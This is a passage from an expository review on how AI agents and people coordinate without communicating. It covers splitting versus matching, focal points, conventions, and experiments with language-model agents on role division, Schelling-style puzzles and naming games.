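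That condition is reasonable on the first step but stricter than it looks on later ones. Once the agents have split successfully, one has taken the red ball and the other the blue, and both can know it. They could then follow the rule "whoever took the ball nearer the top of the list does so again", which would raise their chance of finishing in four steps from 0.27 to 7/8. The 0.27 figure therefore applies only to agents that ignore what has already happened.

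### Why splitting and matching need opposite things

Proposition 4.2 covers agents whose probabilities differ. Suppose A writes the code with probability 0.9 and B does so with probability 0.2. Their overlap is the sum of the smaller probability for each job, which is B's 0.2 for the code plus A's 0.1 for the tests, or 0.3. The total variation distance is 1 minus the overlap, or 0.7. The distance is 0 when two agents have identical probabilities and 1 when they never choose the same job.

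Yuan and colleagues prove that two agents match with probability at most equal to their overlap, and split with probability at most 1 − overlap²/K. In the example, the chance of matching is 0.26, against a limit of 0.3, and the chance of splitting is 0.74, against a limit of 0.955. The limit on matching holds because the chance that both agents pick a given job is the product of their probabilities of picking it, which is never larger than the smaller of the two. The limit on splitting follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives a minimum for the sum of those products.

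Two agents are therefore certain to split if and only if their distance is 1. They are certain to match only if their distance is 0, but a distance of 0 doesn't guarantee a match, because two agents tossing fair coins have identical probabilities and match only half the time.

No fixed amount of difference between agents suits both tasks they must divide and tasks they must do together, so agents that face a mixture have to adjust how much they differ for each task. The best method Yuan and colleagues measured scored 0.78 on balls the agents had to divide and 0 on balls they had to lift together.

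If both agents have the same prompt, raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, makes their shared probabilities more even but leaves the distance between them at 0. Ballestero and colleagues found the expected trade-off, with higher temperatures improving splitting but harming matching.

### Predicting a copy of oneself

An agent cannot avoid colliding with a copy of itself by predicting what the copy will do, because the copy reasons in the same way. Suppose A predicts that B will write the code, so A chooses the tests. B makes the same prediction about A and also chooses the tests. If A foresees this and switches to the code, B does too, and any further reasoning changes both agents' choices in the same way.

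In this game, a deterministic agent that acts on a definite prediction about its copy always makes that prediction false, because it takes the job it expects its copy to leave, and its copy takes the same one. In a matching problem, the same procedure makes the prediction true, because an agent that expects its copy to choose the code will choose the code, and so will the copy. The only prediction that can hold in the two-job game is that the copy is equally likely to take either job.

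Yuan and colleagues' agents showed this pattern when they predicted which ball their partner would choose next. The simplest prediction method was right more than 90% of the time when the agents needed the same ball, but only about 30% of the time when they needed different ones. Seeing the partner's earlier choices didn't help. Predicting still reduced collisions somewhat, because with several balls on the table, an agent that wrongly predicts its partner's choice and avoids that ball can still pick a different one from its partner.

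### Real agents are never exactly alike

Real agents are not perfectly identical, as the symmetry argument assumes. Language models draw their words at random, one agent usually answers slightly before another, and no two agents stay in the same context for long. But a difference makes agents split into roles reliably only if they can all see it and apply a rule to it, or if it lasts long enough to keep steering them toward different roles. A difference that is private and changes every time is at best equivalent to choosing roles at random.

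At a sampling temperature of zero, a model always takes the most likely next token, as *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) explains. At higher temperatures its wording varies more, but its decision doesn't necessarily vary too. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that randomising an agent's final action some of the time kept its decisions more varied than temperature did. Wang (2026), in *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context*, asked four current models to choose at random between two equally good options. The models gave fixed answers or favoured one label instead.

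Wang then gave the models a die, a tool that picks an option at random using weights the agent sets. In the task, a splitting problem, 81 agents on a triangular grid each had to take one of three roles. The goal was for no agent to share a role with any of its six neighbours. The prompt stated the goal and mentioned the tool without saying when to use it, so these agents were at the first level of instruction.

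An agent on this grid can get stuck sharing a role with one neighbour when either of the other roles would clash with two or three neighbours. In trials of single agents in this position, Claude Opus 5.5 used the die to switch roles in 21 of 96 cases. GPT-6.2 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost never did, and no model switched without the die. On the full grid, Opus 5.5 removed every conflict within 22 rounds from one starting arrangement and within 34 from another. The other three models still had 17 to 22 conflicts after 40 rounds.

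When Wang asked for reasons, Opus 5.5 gave the symmetry argument. It explained that a neighbour with the same role sees the same situation, so if both stay put, the conflict remains. But neighbours on the grid never moved at the same moment, so this didn't quite describe their problem. The die instead helped agents escape a trap like the one in the skill game.

Agents can't rely on differences in timing either. Kuhn notes that Angluin's result also covers machines that don't run in step. Such machines may still happen to run in step, so no deterministic program can count on them to drift apart. An agent that moves first helps its partner only if the partner sees the move before choosing.

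Differences in context can help a lot, as Wang found with twelve agents travelling in opposite directions along three lanes. Two agents that met head-on often had different surroundings, such as a third agent that only one of them could see. Without a die, Opus 5.5 agents got past each other in the same round in about half of these meetings, and GPT-6.2 Astra agents in about a fifth. When a blocked agent faced an unchanged situation in the next round, Opus 5.5 changed its answer about half the time, and Astra about one time in twenty.

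The die raised Astra's passing rate to about a half, but it only added noise for Opus 5.5, whose answers already varied. From one starting arrangement, the lanes settled for good in round 72 with the die and round 49 without it. From the other, they settled in round 76 with the die and round 62 without it. Each condition was run only once, so the exact numbers mean little.

A lasting difference in context can also hurt coordination. When Yuan and colleagues showed two agents the same targets in opposite orders, one simple method's success rate rose from 40.7% to 94.7% on targets the agents had to divide, but fell from 96.7% to zero on targets they had to take together.

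Memory can make a temporary difference between agents last. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) put 3, 5 or 11 agents in a ring and asked each to choose a different colour from its neighbours. With only two colours and an odd number of agents, at least one clash is unavoidable. If all the agents start with the same colour, each sees a conflict and switches, so they all end up on the other colour.

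Agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, made almost no progress, while those running on OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often escaped the collisions by waiting. In one run with five agents, three held their colour while the other two kept switching, and the ring reached its best state one step later.

Waiting doesn't break the symmetry if every agent waits. It worked because the agents didn't all start waiting at the same time. Random sampling and the private notes each agent kept between rounds probably helped to vary their timing. On all three rings, a simple program that changed colour with probability 0.3 got closer to the best possible result than o3 did.

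The prompts also gave each agent an ID number. In a smaller trial, an agent running on GPT-5.1 wrote in its notes that if everyone kept choosing the same colour, the agent with the smallest ID should switch and the others should stay. Unlike waiting, this rule breaks the deadlock even when every agent adopts it at once.

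## Focal points: choosing what stands out

The rule in that agent's notes works only if the other agents think of it too. "The agent with the largest ID switches" would have worked just as well, but agents could clash if some followed one rule and some the other. As Lewis saw, settling on one rule for splitting is itself a matching problem, and focal points are one way to solve it.

### Schelling's puzzles

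Schelling (1980) presented the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict*, which first appeared in 1960. He gave a few dozen people puzzles in which they would win a prize by giving the same answer as their partners. He called the sample unscientific, but the answers were far from random:

| Puzzle | What people chose |
|---|---|
| Heads or tails | 36 chose heads and 6 chose tails |
| One square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 chose the upper left corner |
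| Where to meet someone in New York City | More than half chose Grand Central Station |
| What time to meet there | Nearly everyone chose noon |
| Any positive number | Two-fifths chose 1 |
| Any amount of money, which they receive if all name the same amount | 12 of 41 chose $1,000,000 |

Two people choosing at random from the 16 squares would match about 6% of the time, but two people drawn from Schelling's 41 would both have chosen the upper left corner about 34% of the time.

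Each of these answers is salient, meaning it stands out from the alternatives. What stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling's respondents were in New Haven, Connecticut, which he thought might explain the popularity of Grand Central.

A good focal point should also be unique. In another puzzle, two parachutists with identical maps have to find each other. When the map had one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. When it had many houses and one crossroads, people went to the crossroads.

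### Guessing or reasoning as a team

*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) distinguishes three kinds of salience, any of which might lead people to converge on Grand Central. An option has primary salience if people tend to pick it when they aren't trying to match anyone, perhaps because they like it or think of it first. It has secondary salience if people choose it because they expect others to pick it for its primary salience. It has Schelling salience if people would all choose it by following the same rule, such as "choose the one that differs from the rest".

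Mehta and colleagues asked some people just to pick an answer and others to try to match a partner's. The second group's answers matched more often, so shared tastes can't fully explain the matches. Researchers also measure secondary salience by asking people to guess what someone else picked.

There are two main theories of how people get from salience to a choice. In cognitive hierarchy theory, people reason in levels. Someone at level 0 picks whatever appeals to them, someone at level 1 chooses what they expect level-0 people to pick, and so on. In a matching problem, every higher level should choose the option with the most primary salience. In team reasoning, which Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed, each person asks "What rule would work best for us?" rather than "What will my partner do?" and then follows that rule.

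The theories can make different predictions. Suppose people have to choose the same city from Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid. Few would pick Mannheim if they didn't have to match, so someone guessing what others like would choose another city. But Mannheim is the only one that isn't a capital, which makes it a good choice for a team looking for a rule that singles out one city.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, tested this with about 50 people in Amsterdam and 50 in Nottingham. Each group answered 14 multiple-choice questions under three instructions: pick an answer, guess what another participant picked, or try to choose the same answer as a partner. In Amsterdam, 17% guessed that another participant had picked Mannheim, but 44% chose it when trying to coordinate, as team reasoning predicts. In Nottingham, where the options were Calais,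 Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, 51% guessed Paris and 61% chose it when trying to coordinate, although Calais was the odd one out. This result fits cognitive hierarchy theory better. The two cities had different questions, so the contrast may not reflect a difference between Dutch and English people.

Bardsley and colleagues concluded that people are good at recognising which kind of reasoning a problem calls for. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) take a less favourable view in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*. They gave students in San Diego three options on cards, which the students shuffled so that nobody could rely on the order. When the options were James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce and Tianjin, 64% of those trying to coordinate chose Tianjin, the only city. Only 38% chose Shanghai when the other options were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, and the students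 matched no more often than if they had chosen at random.

The students could see that Shanghai was different. When Gneezy and Rottenstreich paid another group to agree on the odd one out, 92% chose it. Famous alternatives seem to make people think about what others will find prominent, even when several options are equally prominent and choosing the odd one out would solve the problem.

Researchers have not settled which theory is right. A third possibility is that people coordinate by choosing the best reply to a partner they assume picks at random. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, designed games to separate this explanation from team reasoning, and people's choices were inconsistent with the random-partner explanation.

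### When the players want different things

In the puzzles so far, players don't care which answer they match on. Schelling also tried a version of heads or tails in which A gets $3 and B gets $2 if both choose heads, and the prizes are reversed if both choose tails. Of 22 people playing as A, 16 chose heads, and so did 15 of the 22 playing as B. A randomly paired A and B would match about 58% of the time, compared with 75% when the prizes were equal.

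In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) found that even tiny differences in payoff can greatly weaken focal points. In one game from their web appendix, players imagine that they are paired with a University of Chicago student and choose one of two places to go. Players often coordinated using salient labels when the payoffs were equal, but the labels lost much of their effect when one player earned slightly more at one place and the other player earned slightly more at the other.

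Crawford and colleagues suggest that people in such games reason in levels. In Schelling's version, A prefers heads and B prefers tails. If each expects the other to choose the larger prize, A chooses tails and B chooses heads, so they fail to match. If both foresee this and switch, they fail again. A difference in payoffs gives players something to consider besides the label, and players who reason about it to the same depth make different choices.

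Agents in the two-job game share one score, but they could have the same trouble if each also had a reason to prefer one job, for instance because its own user wanted the code finished first.

### Measuring agreement

The coordination index is the probability that two different players, drawn at random from a group, chose the same option. If n players choose and mⱼ of them choose option j, the index is

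CI = Σⱼ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose ten people choose among five evenings. Six choose Saturday, three choose Friday and one chooses Monday. The index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 36/90, or 0.4. Multiplying by the number of options, five, gives a normalised index of 2. Random choice would give about 1 on average, and complete agreement on one evening would give 5.

In a splitting problem, the same index is the chance of a collision. If two of these ten people had needed to choose different evenings, they would have succeeded 60% of the time, compared with about 80% if they had chosen at random.

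### Do language models find the same things salient?

The largest test of focal points on language models is *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, by Ido Aharon and colleagues. They put the Amsterdam and Nottingham questions to more than 20 models. Their main comparison with people uses seven open-weight models, which anyone can download: three Llama models, two Qwen models and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders. The basic "coordinate" prompt gave the goal, the options, the payoffs and the fact that the partner was another language model, but no advice on how to coordinate.

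The table shows the normalised index, averaged over the questions. The scores for Llama and Qwen are based on answers pooled within each family. "Culture" is a longer prompt. Its "coordinate" version told the model that its partner was human and that they were both from Amsterdam, or both from Nottingham.

| City and instruction | People | Llama | Llama, "culture" | Qwen | Qwen, "culture" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
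| Amsterdam: pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam: guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 2.58 | 1.82 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam: coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham: pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 2.48 | 1.99 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham: guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.47 | 2.11 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham: coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

The models score much higher than people on "pick", where nobody is trying to match, only because their answers vary less. The change from "pick" to "coordinate" is more revealing. In Nottingham, people went from 1.20 to 2.18 once they had a reason to match, while Qwen went from 1.99 to 2.14. People changed their answers to match each other, while the models mostly gave the answers they would have given anyway.

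Some of the models' agreement may come from the order of the list rather than from shared ideas about the options. Suppose a model always picks the first of five options. If the three random orders begin with three different options, the model will choose each of those options 30 times and score about 1.6, well above chance. The researchers found that models often chose the first option, and that some justified this by assuming another model would do the same. The first option is a good focal point for two agents that see the same list, but it fails when their lists are in different orders.

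Models agree more easily when they come from the same family. Models from different families can each have a consistent idea of what is natural and still disagree. When Aharon and colleagues pooled all seven models, the models remained competitive with people in Amsterdam but fell clearly behind people in Nottingham on "guess" and "coordinate". They write that people in Nottingham also did better than models from a single family, though their own averages put the Llama models ahead.

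### The same options under different descriptions

Bacharach pointed out that what stands out depends on how players describe their options to themselves. For example, one of the Nottingham questions asked for a choice among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. Someone who thinks of them as holiday destinations might choose Florida, as most people trying to coordinate did. Someone who sorts them by country will notice that only Ontario is in Canada. Given the basic prompt, the models tended to choose the first place on the list.

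Aharon and colleagues then tried a "saliency" prompt, which recommended choosing an option entirely different from the others. The models almost always chose Ontario, and their score on "coordinate" was 2.86, nearly identical to the human score of 2.88. Models and people might still fail to coordinate with each other, because a model that chose Ontario would not match a person who chose Florida.

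Another question offered the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. When guessing or coordinating, people mostly chose 2000. Many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. In a question about prizes, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose "win money", while models most often chose "win chocolate". With the saliency prompt, they most often chose "win nothing" instead, the only option that isn't a prize.

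The researchers also had the language model GPT-5.2 sort the answers by four features that can make an option stand out: being the only one with some property, being the only one without it, lying in the middle, or being an extreme. People in Nottingham drew on three of these, while GPT-oss-120B concentrated on options in the middle. The middle of a list of prizes or places isn't always obvious, so this finding also depends on GPT-5.2's judgment.

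The culture prompt raised the index for both families under all three instructions. On a question about days and times, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models had split between two answers without the prompt, but with it they nearly all chose Saturday night and scored 4.74 out of 5. The prompt didn't help with Florida. It also changed several things at once, because it gave the agents a shared home town and a human partner as well as advice about what to consider. A prompt that listed and ranked the four features did little, though it sounds closer to a theory of focal points.

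Aharon and colleagues also ran GPT-oss at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and found that more reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes a decline. At high effort, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first item on the list anyway. With the culture prompt added, it chose 1978 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year, and red from a list of colours because red is the club's colour. Both facts are true, but a partner who hasn't thought of football will choose something else.

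Models and people together coordinated less well than people alone. When Aharon and colleagues mixed human answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, the index for "coordinate" in Nottingham fell by 0.87 compared with people alone. It fell by 0.49 with the culture prompt and by 1.04 with the saliency prompt. A prompt that helps models agree with one another can therefore make them worse at coordinating with people.

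Most of these models are at least a year old. Newer ones may well choose Saturday night, as GPT-5.6 Luna's high matching scores in Sinishaw and colleagues' games suggest. But a better model doesn't automatically choose what its partner would choose, as the prime number example shows.

Aharon and colleagues also tested whether models can use salience to predict where people will be. They gave models terrain maps from 65 real searches for missing hikers and asked where each hiker was likely to be found. Prompts about human movement and prominent terrain reduced the average error by at most 11 metres across all cases. In the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 classified as ending near a prominent feature, the best prompt reduced the error from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 was given the hiker's true location for that classification, so a rescue team couldn't tell in advance which cases would benefit.

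### Dividing things without talking

The Bargaining Table, another game in the same paper, is closer to a division of labour. Two players, Blue and Orange, each have a square on a nine-by-nine board scattered with disks of different values. Without talking, each player assigns every disk to Blue or Orange. If they agree on a disk, the player they assign it to gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Five disks can be divided in 32 ways, and each division is a Nash equilibrium if both players choose it.

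The division that stands out gives each disk to the nearest player. In the first game, the disks are worth 12 points in total, and this rule gives each player 6. If both players claim every disk, each loses 2.4 points. If Blue claims every disk while Orange follows the rule, Blue gets 4.8 and Orange loses 1.2.

Aharon and colleagues had GPT-oss play against choices recorded from university students in an earlier study. The prompt explained the rules and gave the positions of the squares and disks, but didn't suggest using distance, so the model was at the first level of instruction. These are the totals over ten games:

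| Blue | Orange | Blue's points | Orange's points | Together | Share of value in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 | 36% |
| Gives each disk to the nearest player | Students | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 | 26% |
| GPT-oss-120B | Students | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 | 30% |
| Claims every disk | Students | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 | 53% |
| Claims every disk | Claims every disk | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 | 100% |

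The last column follows from the others. When both players claim everything, each loses 20% of the value of all the disks, so the disks must be worth 104 points in total. Each disputed point lowers the pair's joint score by 1.4 points, which is the point nobody receives plus two penalties of 0.2, so the joint score shows how many points were in dispute.

GPT-oss-120B disagreed with the students less than they disagreed with one another, and came close to the nearest-player rule. The smaller GPT-oss-20B did worse, but this lowered the students' scores rather than its own. The students averaged 18.8 points with the small model and 32.0 with the large one, while both models averaged about 28.5. Asking the larger model to aim for the highest joint score raised its own average by only about half a point and the students' by less than a point. As with the Nottingham questions, more reasoning made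 no consistent difference.

The table also shows why this game is harder than a team problem. Against the students, Blue did best by claiming every disk. An agent that cared only about its own points would have had an incentive to do the same, even though this would greatly hurt its partner.

### Which thing has to stand out

Suppose writing the code is the more salient job in the two-job game, perhaps because the prompt mentions it first, and each agent independently chooses it 90% of the time. The agents then choose the same job with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. That would work well if they needed to match, but they need to split, so they succeed only 18% of the time, well below the 50% they would get by tossing coins.

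Now suppose a whole assignment of agents to jobs stands out. The code is in A's folder and the testing tools are in B's, and both agents can see this. Giving each job to the agent whose folder holds what the job needs makes A the coder and B the tester. If each agent independently follows that assignment 90% of the time and does the other job otherwise, they take different jobs whenever both follow it or both depart from it, which happens 82% of the time.

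| What stands out | Chance of choosing the same job | Chance of splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each agent tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| One job, which each agent chooses 90% of the time | 82% | 18% |
| One assignment, which each agent follows 90% of the time | 18% | 82% |

Without such a cue, agents can't reliably coordinate by trying to outguess each other. A level-1 agent would take on the tests if it expected a level-0 partner to write the code, but two copies of a model are likely to reason to the same depth and choose the same job. Team reasoning is more promising, but the team still needs a rule that gives its members different jobs. "Choose the most obvious job" fails because it gives them all the same one. A prompt about focal points also did badly on DivvyBench, the ball-clearing test by Yuan and colleagues.

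Schelling's collection contains two puzzles in which one assignment stands out. In the first, one player receives a sheet marked with an X and the other a blank sheet. Each may add or erase an X, and they win only if exactly one sheet ends up with an X. They succeed if both leave their sheets alone. Like Lewis's two callers, they follow the same rule from different starting positions.

In the other puzzle, three players called A, B and C each write the three letters in some order. If all three write the same order, the player whose letter comes first gets $3, the next gets $2 and the last gets $1. Players choosing at random would all match one time in 36. In Schelling's sample, 9 of 12 As, 10 of 12 Bs and 14 of 16 Cs wrote ABC, so a random trio would agree on it about 55% of the time. The Cs accepted the smallest prize because ABC was the only order they could expect the others to write.

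*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* distinguishes between cues that come from labels on the options and cues that come from labels on the players. To split the options among themselves, players need something that connects the two. In the alphabet puzzle, the players' names are also the things they have to put in order. In the Bargaining Table, distance connects each disk to a player. Being important or first on the list does not connect a job to one agent rather than another.

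Even nearness can fail if agents apply it wrongly. Suppose both agents are closer to the code than to the tests, but A is closer to the code than B is. If each takes the job nearest to it, both will write the code. The rule "the agent nearer to the code writes it, and the other writes the tests" still works, but each agent has to know both agents' positions. If the agents are equally near the code, they need another cue.

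A salient assignment can also be a poor one. Schelling suggested in *The strategy of conflict* (1980) that social roles partly rest on expectations of the same kind, and that people can be trapped in a role because it is the only one that everyone can identify without discussion. In the earlier example where A is the better programmer, the agents earn 0.6 instead of 1 if they assign roles by nearness and B is nearer to the code. If both agents also know about A's skill, they have two sensible rules that give opposite assignments, and they score 0 if they follow different ones.

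## Conventions: how precedent and asymmetry fix roles

A focal point has to work on the first attempt. Agents that face the same problem repeatedly can also go by what happened last time, so a division of labour that began by luck, or because it stood out, may become one that everybody counts on. Lewis developed this idea in *Convention* (1969).

### Lewis's five clauses

Suppose A and B play the two-job game every morning, and A always writes the code while B writes the tests. For Lewis, a regularity like this is a convention if five conditions hold whenever the situation recurs, and if it is common knowledge among the agents that they hold:

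| Clause | In the two-job game |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone conforms to the regularity. | A codes and B tests every morning. |
| 2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform. | A expects B to test, and B expects A to code. |
| 3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. | This holds exactly, because the agents share one score. |
| 4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that all but one do. | If B is testing, both agents want A to code, which scores 1 instead of 0. |
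| 5. Everyone would feel the same way about some other regularity that is incompatible with this one. | A could test every morning while B coded. |

The definition applies only to situations that recur, so two agents that split the jobs perfectly in a single game have no convention. Two agents whose developer gave each its job privately also have no convention, because neither has any idea what the other will do, even though they conform every morning. The coin-toss equilibrium fails clause 4, because if B tosses a coin, neither agent has a reason to want A to toss one too. If only A had the tools to write code, the division wouldn't be a convention, because it would have no workable alternative.

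Lewis eventually allowed occasional exceptions in his definition of convention. Any definition that covers language models must do the same, because a model that samples its words will sometimes depart from its usual behavior.

Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have criticized the demand for common knowledge, which looks excessive in the two-job game. If A thinks B will write the tests with probability q, coding earns A q on average and testing earns 1 − q, so A should code whenever q is above one half. A doesn't need a view about what B believes about A's beliefs. Tyler Burge similarly objects to the idea that people must know of an alternative to their convention. He imagines an isolated society whose members believe, for religious reasons, that theirs is the only possible language. Burge still counts their language as conventional, because they could have learned another that would have served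 about as well.

Common knowledge matters more when agents reason about each other's beliefs. Suppose A has always coded but suspects that B thinks A is about to change jobs. A should then expect B to change too, which gives A a reason to change, even though neither wanted to. Common knowledge of the practice rules out such suspicions at every level. Without it, an agent that simply extrapolates from the past can still follow a convention, but one that thinks several steps ahead may abandon it.

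Margaret Gilbert objects that Lewis's account of convention leaves out obligation. If a circle of friends has a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties, its members ought to send them, and in her view the convention can survive even when few people do. Lewis expected this objection and argued that conventions tend to become norms. Other people expect you to conform, conforming suits both their preferences and your own, and those who see you fail to do so are likely to blame or distrust you. Gilbert answers that a tendency isn't enough, since rational agents could follow such a convention without treating it as a norm.

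Two programs that divide the work the same way every morning might have no sense of obligation to keep doing so. If they share a score, this would matter little, because an agent that breaks the pattern lowers its own score. Obligation would matter more if one of them could gain by switching.

### What a precedent leaves open

In Lewis's account, each repetition makes a solution stand out more, until everyone expects it. Gilbert doubts that precedent alone can do this. *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?* (Goyal and Janssen, 1996) takes up her argument. Agent A has a reason to repeat yesterday's job only if agent B will repeat its own, and B is in the same position. Perfectly rational agents could therefore remember who did which job yesterday and still have no reason to expect the same today.

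A precedent also fits more than one rule. If agent A coded and agent B tested on Monday, they might keep those jobs on Tuesday or swap them. If Tuesday's jobs are writing the manual and releasing the program, the agents first have to agree on which is more like coding. Robert Sugden concludes from such problems that learning can't replace salience, because agents draw the same lesson from the same history only if the same patterns seem natural to them.

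### Toss a coin until it works

Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, worked out how players with identical preferences can use precedents to reach coordination and then keep it. Bhaskar (1997), in *Breaking the Symmetry*, applies their procedure to splitting problems, including one with the same payoffs as the two-job game:

1. Choose a job by tossing a coin.
2. If both agents chose the same job, toss again in the next round.
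3. If they chose different jobs, keep those jobs from then on.

Identical agents can follow this procedure because their coin tosses can differ, and they remember the result. Each round of tossing succeeds with probability 1/2. Let E be the average number of rounds up to and including the first success. The agents always play one round, and half the time they have to start again, so E = 1 + E/2. This gives E = 2, which means an average of one failed round before they settle.

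The chance that the agents still haven't split after ten rounds is about 0.1%. Over those ten rounds, the procedure earns 9 points on average, compared with 5 for agents that toss a coin every time and 10 for agents with assigned roles.

Larger teams benefit even more if they can keep partial successes. Suppose n agents face n jobs, and any agent that finds itself alone on a job keeps it, while the others draw again from the remaining jobs. The average number of rounds to a clean split then grows slowly:

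| Agents and jobs | Everyone redraws after a failure | Only the agents that collided redraw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 26 | 3.5 |

Goyal and Janssen assume that the players see every action and payoff and remember all of them. In the two-job game, an agent only has to remember its own last job and whether the team scored, because a score of 1 means that its partner did the other job. But it has to get the score after every round and keep the same partner. In a team of three or more, an agent can't tell from a score of 0 whether it was among those that collided, so it also needs to see how many agents chose each job. An agent that starts each task with an empty memory needs a written note.

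In some matching problems, a failed attempt helps the agents coordinate on the next one. Goyal and Janssen describe a case with three options that have no shared names. If A picks one option and B picks another, both can see that only one remains untried, and they can meet there in the next round. They need 1.67 rounds on average, compared with 2 if there were only two options. In the two-job game, by contrast, a collision leaves the agents as alike as before, so they have to toss again.

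In the last step of the procedure, after a successful split, the agents could keep their jobs or swap them every round, and they would never collide either way. Haller and Crawford allow both patterns, but Goyal and Janssen, and also Bhaskar, object that A cannot tell from the payoffs which one B has in mind.

Over two rounds, agents that share a rule earn 1/2 in the first and 3/4 in the second, for a total of 1.25. (Bhaskar's table has 1.5 here, apparently by mistake.) If one agent keeps its job after a split while the other swaps, they earn a total of 0.75, less than the 1 they would get by ignoring the past. Agents that choose at random between keeping and swapping earn 1 on average, so the precedent doesn't help them. The agents' problem of splitting the jobs has become one of choosing the same rule.

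Bhaskar shows that a small conflict of interest can settle whether people keep their roles or swap them. In one example, a phone call cuts out twice, and each time the person who waits earns 2 and the person who calls back earns 1. If the same person must call back both times, each has a lot to gain by waiting, and in Bhaskar's model they reconnect after the first cut only 41% of the time. If they swap roles after the first cut, both end up with the same total, so each can toss a fair coin to decide whether to call first, and they reconnect 50% of the time. Swapping is better for both, and each can work that out alone.

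Agents in the two-job game have no such conflict, but practice can break the tie between keeping jobs and swapping them. If agents get better at a job by doing it, they earn more by keeping their jobs, and both can see why.

### Rules that use an irrelevant difference

Agents can skip the coin tosses if they already differ in a way that both can see, even one unrelated to the work. The biologist John Maynard Smith used this idea to explain how animals might settle disputes over territory without fighting. Suppose a territory is worth 2. Two animals that share it get 1 each, and an animal that fights while the other retreats gets the full 2. If both fight, each gets −1 on average, because the harm from an injury outweighs the value of the territory.

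If nothing distinguishes the animals, the stable pattern is for each to fight half the time, which earns 1/2 on average. Now suppose one arrived first and counts as the owner. If owners are ready to fight and intruders retreat, no fight happens, and an animal that is owner and intruder equally often averages 1. Neither gains by breaking the rule, since an owner that offered to share would get 1 instead of 2, and an intruder that fought would get −1 instead of 0. The owner needn't be stronger, and on these payoffs the opposite rule, under which owners leave, would be just as stable.

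Sugden uses rules of possession as examples of conventions that don't fit Lewis's definition. Lewis requires that everyone want everyone to conform, but an intruder would rather the owner broke the rule and shared. Sugden drops that requirement in his own theory. The problem doesn't arise in the two-job game, where the agents share a score.

Robert Aumann's concept of a correlated equilibrium covers rules of this kind. A device picks a combination of actions at random and gives each player its own part. The result is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring its instruction while the others follow theirs. In the two-job game, the device could choose between "A codes, B tests" and the reverse, and agents that followed it would always score 1. A traffic light does the same for drivers, but they still need a convention for reading it, since going on red and stopping on green would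 work equally well.

A single coin toss that everyone can see is enough for agents to match their choices. Suppose two people want to eat together but prefer different restaurants, and each gets 2 at their favourite, 1 at the other and 0 alone. If they randomise separately, they can expect 2/3 each. If both follow the same coin toss, they can expect 3/2 each. But two identical agents can't use the toss to decide which of them should code, because both see the same result. A signal can give them different roles only if it identifies particular agents, or if the rule for interpreting it uses something that tells them apart.

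### How visible groups acquire roles

In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor studies such differences in whole populations. Members of a large population might meet in random pairs to play the two-job game and learn by imitating whoever does well. If they can't tell one another apart, the best they can do is split evenly between coding and testing, and half of all pairs still fail.

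Suppose that half the members are visibly blue and half green, and that they can learn to act differently depending on whom they meet. Mixed pairs can then settle on a rule such as "blue codes, green tests" and always succeed. Pairs of the same colour still fail half the time, so the overall success rate rises from 50% to 75%. Colour makes nobody better at either job, and early luck decides which group does which job.

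One role may be better than the other. If the coder in a successful pair earns 2 and the tester earns 1, green members earn less in every mixed pair because they do the testing. None of them gains by refusing to test, because both members of the pair would then code and earn nothing. O'Connor argues that inequality can arise this way without prejudice or any difference in ability. Among AI agents, the visible difference might be which company made the model. A mixed team could end up giving all the testing to one company's agents only because the first few pairs happened to do so.

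### Language models agree on a letter

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language models form conventions by having them play the naming game. In each interaction, a program picked two of 24 agents at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see their last five interactions. The letters appeared in a different random order each time, so agents couldn't rely on position in the list.

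The prompt described a two-player game, with no mention of a larger group. It included instructions to think step by step and examine the history, but no advice on how to use that history. This puts the agents only slightly above the first level of instruction.

With all four models, the whole group came to use one letter. Three of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so by about round 15, with roughly as many pairings in a round as there are agents. Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also agreed, at a similar speed. All four models are more than two years old, and newer ones may behave differently.

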